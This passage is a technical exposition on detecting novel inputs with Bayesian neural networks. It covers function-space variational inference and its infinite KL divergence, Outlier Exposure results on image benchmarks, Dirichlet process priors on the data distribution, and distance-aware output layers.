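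This divergence is often infinite. In a network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, where w has a standard Gaussian distribution under q, f(2) is always exactly twice f(1). Under a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, that relation has probability zero. A KL divergence is infinite when Q gives positive probability to something that has probability zero under P, so here it is infinite with a measurement set of just two inputs. For a network with a million weights, it is infinite once the set contains more than a million inputs.

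Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, proved that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's distribution over functions and the prior is infinite for nearly all common networks when the prior is a Gaussian process with infinitely many degrees of freedom. The divergence is also infinite between one-layer ReLU networks of different widths if their weights have probability densities. In these cases the variational objective is minus infinity for every candidate q, so maximising it is meaningless.

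The 2019 method avoids this in practice by averaging over randomly chosen measurement sets instead of taking the supremum. The average can be finite, but it understates the penalty. Burt and colleagues tested the idea on Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior and the true divergence are available. The approximation that used new measurement inputs at every step came closest to the exact posterior, but all the approximations overfitted to some degree.

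*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the divergence finite by deriving P from a weight prior on the same architecture. If the divergence between the two weight distributions is finite, the divergence between the resulting distributions over functions is finite too. Cinquin and Bamler (2024) object, in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, that this brings back the difficulty of choosing a sensible weight prior, which was the reason for moving to functions.

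Cinquin and Bamler instead change the divergence. They replace the network with a linear approximation around its mean weights, so that a Gaussian over the weights gives a Gaussian process over functions. They then add independent noise with the same small variance to every function value under both P and Q. With this noise, no exact relation such as f(2) = 2f(1) holds under either distribution, so the divergence is finite.

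In the one-weight example, with inputs 1 and 2 and an RBF length scale of 1, adding 0.1 to each variance gives a divergence of 1.21 nats. Adding 0.001 gives 3.46, and adding 0.000001 gives 6.91. The penalty therefore depends on a constant the designer has to set. Cinquin and Bamler report that their method reproduces properties of the chosen prior, such as smoothness and periodicity, and detects novel inputs about as well as competing Bayesian methods.

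The designer also has to choose the measurement inputs. In the linear model, if x₂ is zero at every measurement input as well as every training input, neither term of the objective depends on w₂. Any distribution over w₂ then scores equally well, so the uncertainty at (1, 3) could be anything. The stated prior affects the prediction there only if at least one measurement input has a nonzero x₂.

Cinquin and Bamler point out that one can usually bound the region containing all the inputs of interest. This is easy for images, since every pixel value has a fixed range, but covering the region is hard. Measurement images with independent random pixels would nearly all look like static, and enforcing the prior on static does not necessarily enforce it on photographs of teapots. Photographs of other objects would probably work better, but the designer would then already be choosing examples of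 novel inputs.

### Training on outliers

This choice is explicit in Outlier Exposure, a non-Bayesian training method that adds a set of outliers to the training data and penalises confident predictions on them. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, observed that networks trained this way detected novel inputs better than Bayesian networks did. They suspected that the extra data caused the difference, and tested this by giving Bayesian networks the same data.

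The simplest method adds a "none" class and labels every outlier with it. Another counts each outlier once with every possible label. With two classes, an outlier then multiplies the likelihood by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "cat". This factor is 0.0099 for a network that gives a teapot p = 0.99, and 0.25 for one that gives it p = 0.5. Each such teapot multiplies the odds in favour of the second network by about 25, even if the two networks agree on every cat and dog. The remaining two methods treat an even split between the classes as the outlier's correct label.

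The posterior is now conditioned on evidence about teapots, but its samples need not disagree about them for the prediction to be uncertain. If every sample has learned to output 0.5 for teapots, the mutual information is zero. With a "none" class, every sample can assign the teapot to that class with high probability. In both cases, the networks detect the teapot because they have learned what to output for similar inputs.

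The table shows the share of novel inputs that each method wrongly accepted, averaged over six datasets, when its threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs. The outliers were small ImageNet photographs.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 17.7 | 69.4 | 22.4 | 52.4 | 81.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 10.6 | 61.4 | 10.1 | 32.3 | 73.3 |
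| Single network, Outlier Exposure | 5.4 | 16.2 | 2.1 | 22.8 | 54.0 |
| Laplace approximation | 19.4 | 68.7 | 17.1 | 53.6 | 81.3 |
| Laplace, "none" class | 6.6 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 47.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the Laplace approximation alone was no better than a single network, while adding outliers to the training data cut the error rate by more than half. The ordinary network trained with outliers showed most of the same improvement. This supports Kristiadi and colleagues' explanation, although their Laplace approximation was crude because it ignored correlations between weights. Adding a "none" class to deep ensembles also reduced their error rate on CIFAR-10, from 32.3 to 17.0 per cent.

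A distribution over weights still had some advantages. In a two-dimensional example, the ordinary network trained on outliers was overconfident far beyond them, while the Bayesian versions were less confident there. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Bayesian networks trained on outliers were generally better calibrated than the ordinary one. The Bayesian version with a "none" class was less well calibrated than the other Bayesian versions, probably because corruption made familiar images look more like outliers.

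When Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the ImageNet photographs with noise made by scrambling and blurring the training images, the error rate of the "none" class method rose from 20.1 to 26.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to 10.5 per cent on SVHN. They consider the extra computation for training with outliers negligible, about the same as doubling the batch size. The bigger obstacle, in their view, is that it is unclear how to obtain suitable outliers in specialised fields such as medicine.

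Outlier training can also make predictions less accurate under covariate shift. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one of them trained with Outlier Exposure on photographs of other objects. The one trained on outliers was better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar object, but no better at detecting handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It was also less accurate on ordinary test images, and its accuracy on shifted versions of familiar classes was over 10 per cent lower.

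A car in snow may have more in common with some of the outliers than with the training cars. If so, training a network to make uncertain predictions on those outliers may also make it uncertain about the car, which would explain the loss of accuracy. Kristiadi and colleagues found little change in accuracy on ordinary test images, so the loss may depend on the outliers and the training procedure. For corrupted images, they mainly report calibration, which does not show whether accuracy fell. Li and colleagues tested single networks, but adding the same penalty to a Bayesian likelihood would also raise the posterior probability of networks that are uncertain about the car in snow.

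### Priors on the data distribution

In *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, Vashishtha (2026) proposes putting the prior on the distribution that produced the data. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over probability distributions. The designer chooses a base measure F₀, which is the distribution of inputs and labels expected before seeing any data, and a number α that sets how much data it takes to outweigh F₀. After n training examples, the expected data distribution is a mixture that gives weight n/(α + n) to the training examples and α/(α + n) to F₀.

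Sampling a network takes three steps:

1. Draw a set of invented examples, each with an input and a label, from F₀.
2. Draw random weights for the real and invented examples, which add up to 1.
3. Train a network to minimise the weighted loss.

Repeating this produces networks trained on the same real examples but different invented ones. They tend to agree near the real data and disagree where they have only invented labels to fit. One network might learn from an invented example that a teapot is a cat, and another that it is a dog, so the uncertainty appears as disagreement between networks. In Outlier Exposure, by contrast, every network learns the same even split for a teapot.

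Vashishtha tested the method on 300 points in a ring with an empty centre. The invented inputs were drawn uniformly from a square that included the centre, and their labels came from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.5. Across ten networks, mutual information was 1.41 nats in the centre and 0.18 on the ring, a ratio of about eight. For a deep ensemble, the values were 0.29 and 0.06, a ratio of about five.

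The base measure accounts for much of this result. The empty centre covers about an eighth of the square, so roughly 6 of the 50 invented examples for each network fell inside it. Their labels were random and varied more than the real ones. A base measure that excluded the centre would have put no examples there. Vashishtha cites a theorem that a Dirichlet process can produce only distributions whose support lies within that of the base measure.

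An experiment in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, shows the same dependence. The program had to make 20 correct moves in a row to reach a reward. To encourage exploration, the designer added invented examples that gave unvisited positions random rewards between 0 and 1. The program succeeded in all ten runs with these examples and in none without them, so its success depended on an assumption the designer had supplied.

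Choosing a base measure is much harder for images than for points in a square, because uniformly random pixels would again produce little but static. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) leaves the design of base measures for complex images to future work. Its experiments bound a classifier's error on new MNIST digits. The bounds do not grow with the number of weights, but they apply only to digits from the training distribution and give no guarantee for images from outside that distribution.

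### Output layers that measure distance

Designers can also replace the network's final layer with a distance-aware output layer, which is a Gaussian process, or an approximation to one, that takes the network's last features as inputs. With an RBF kernel, its uncertainty returns to the prior level as the features move away from those of the training data. This method requires only one network and no training on outliers.

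Like any feature distance, this fails if the earlier layers map an aeroplane to the features of a cat. To prevent that, designers can limit how much those layers shrink distances between inputs. But if the layers preserve pixel distances too closely, the RBF kernel's problem with images returns. A useful layer would have to discard the difference between a car in sunshine and a car in snow while preserving the difference between a car and a deer. Labels for sunny cars alone do not determine which differences to discard.
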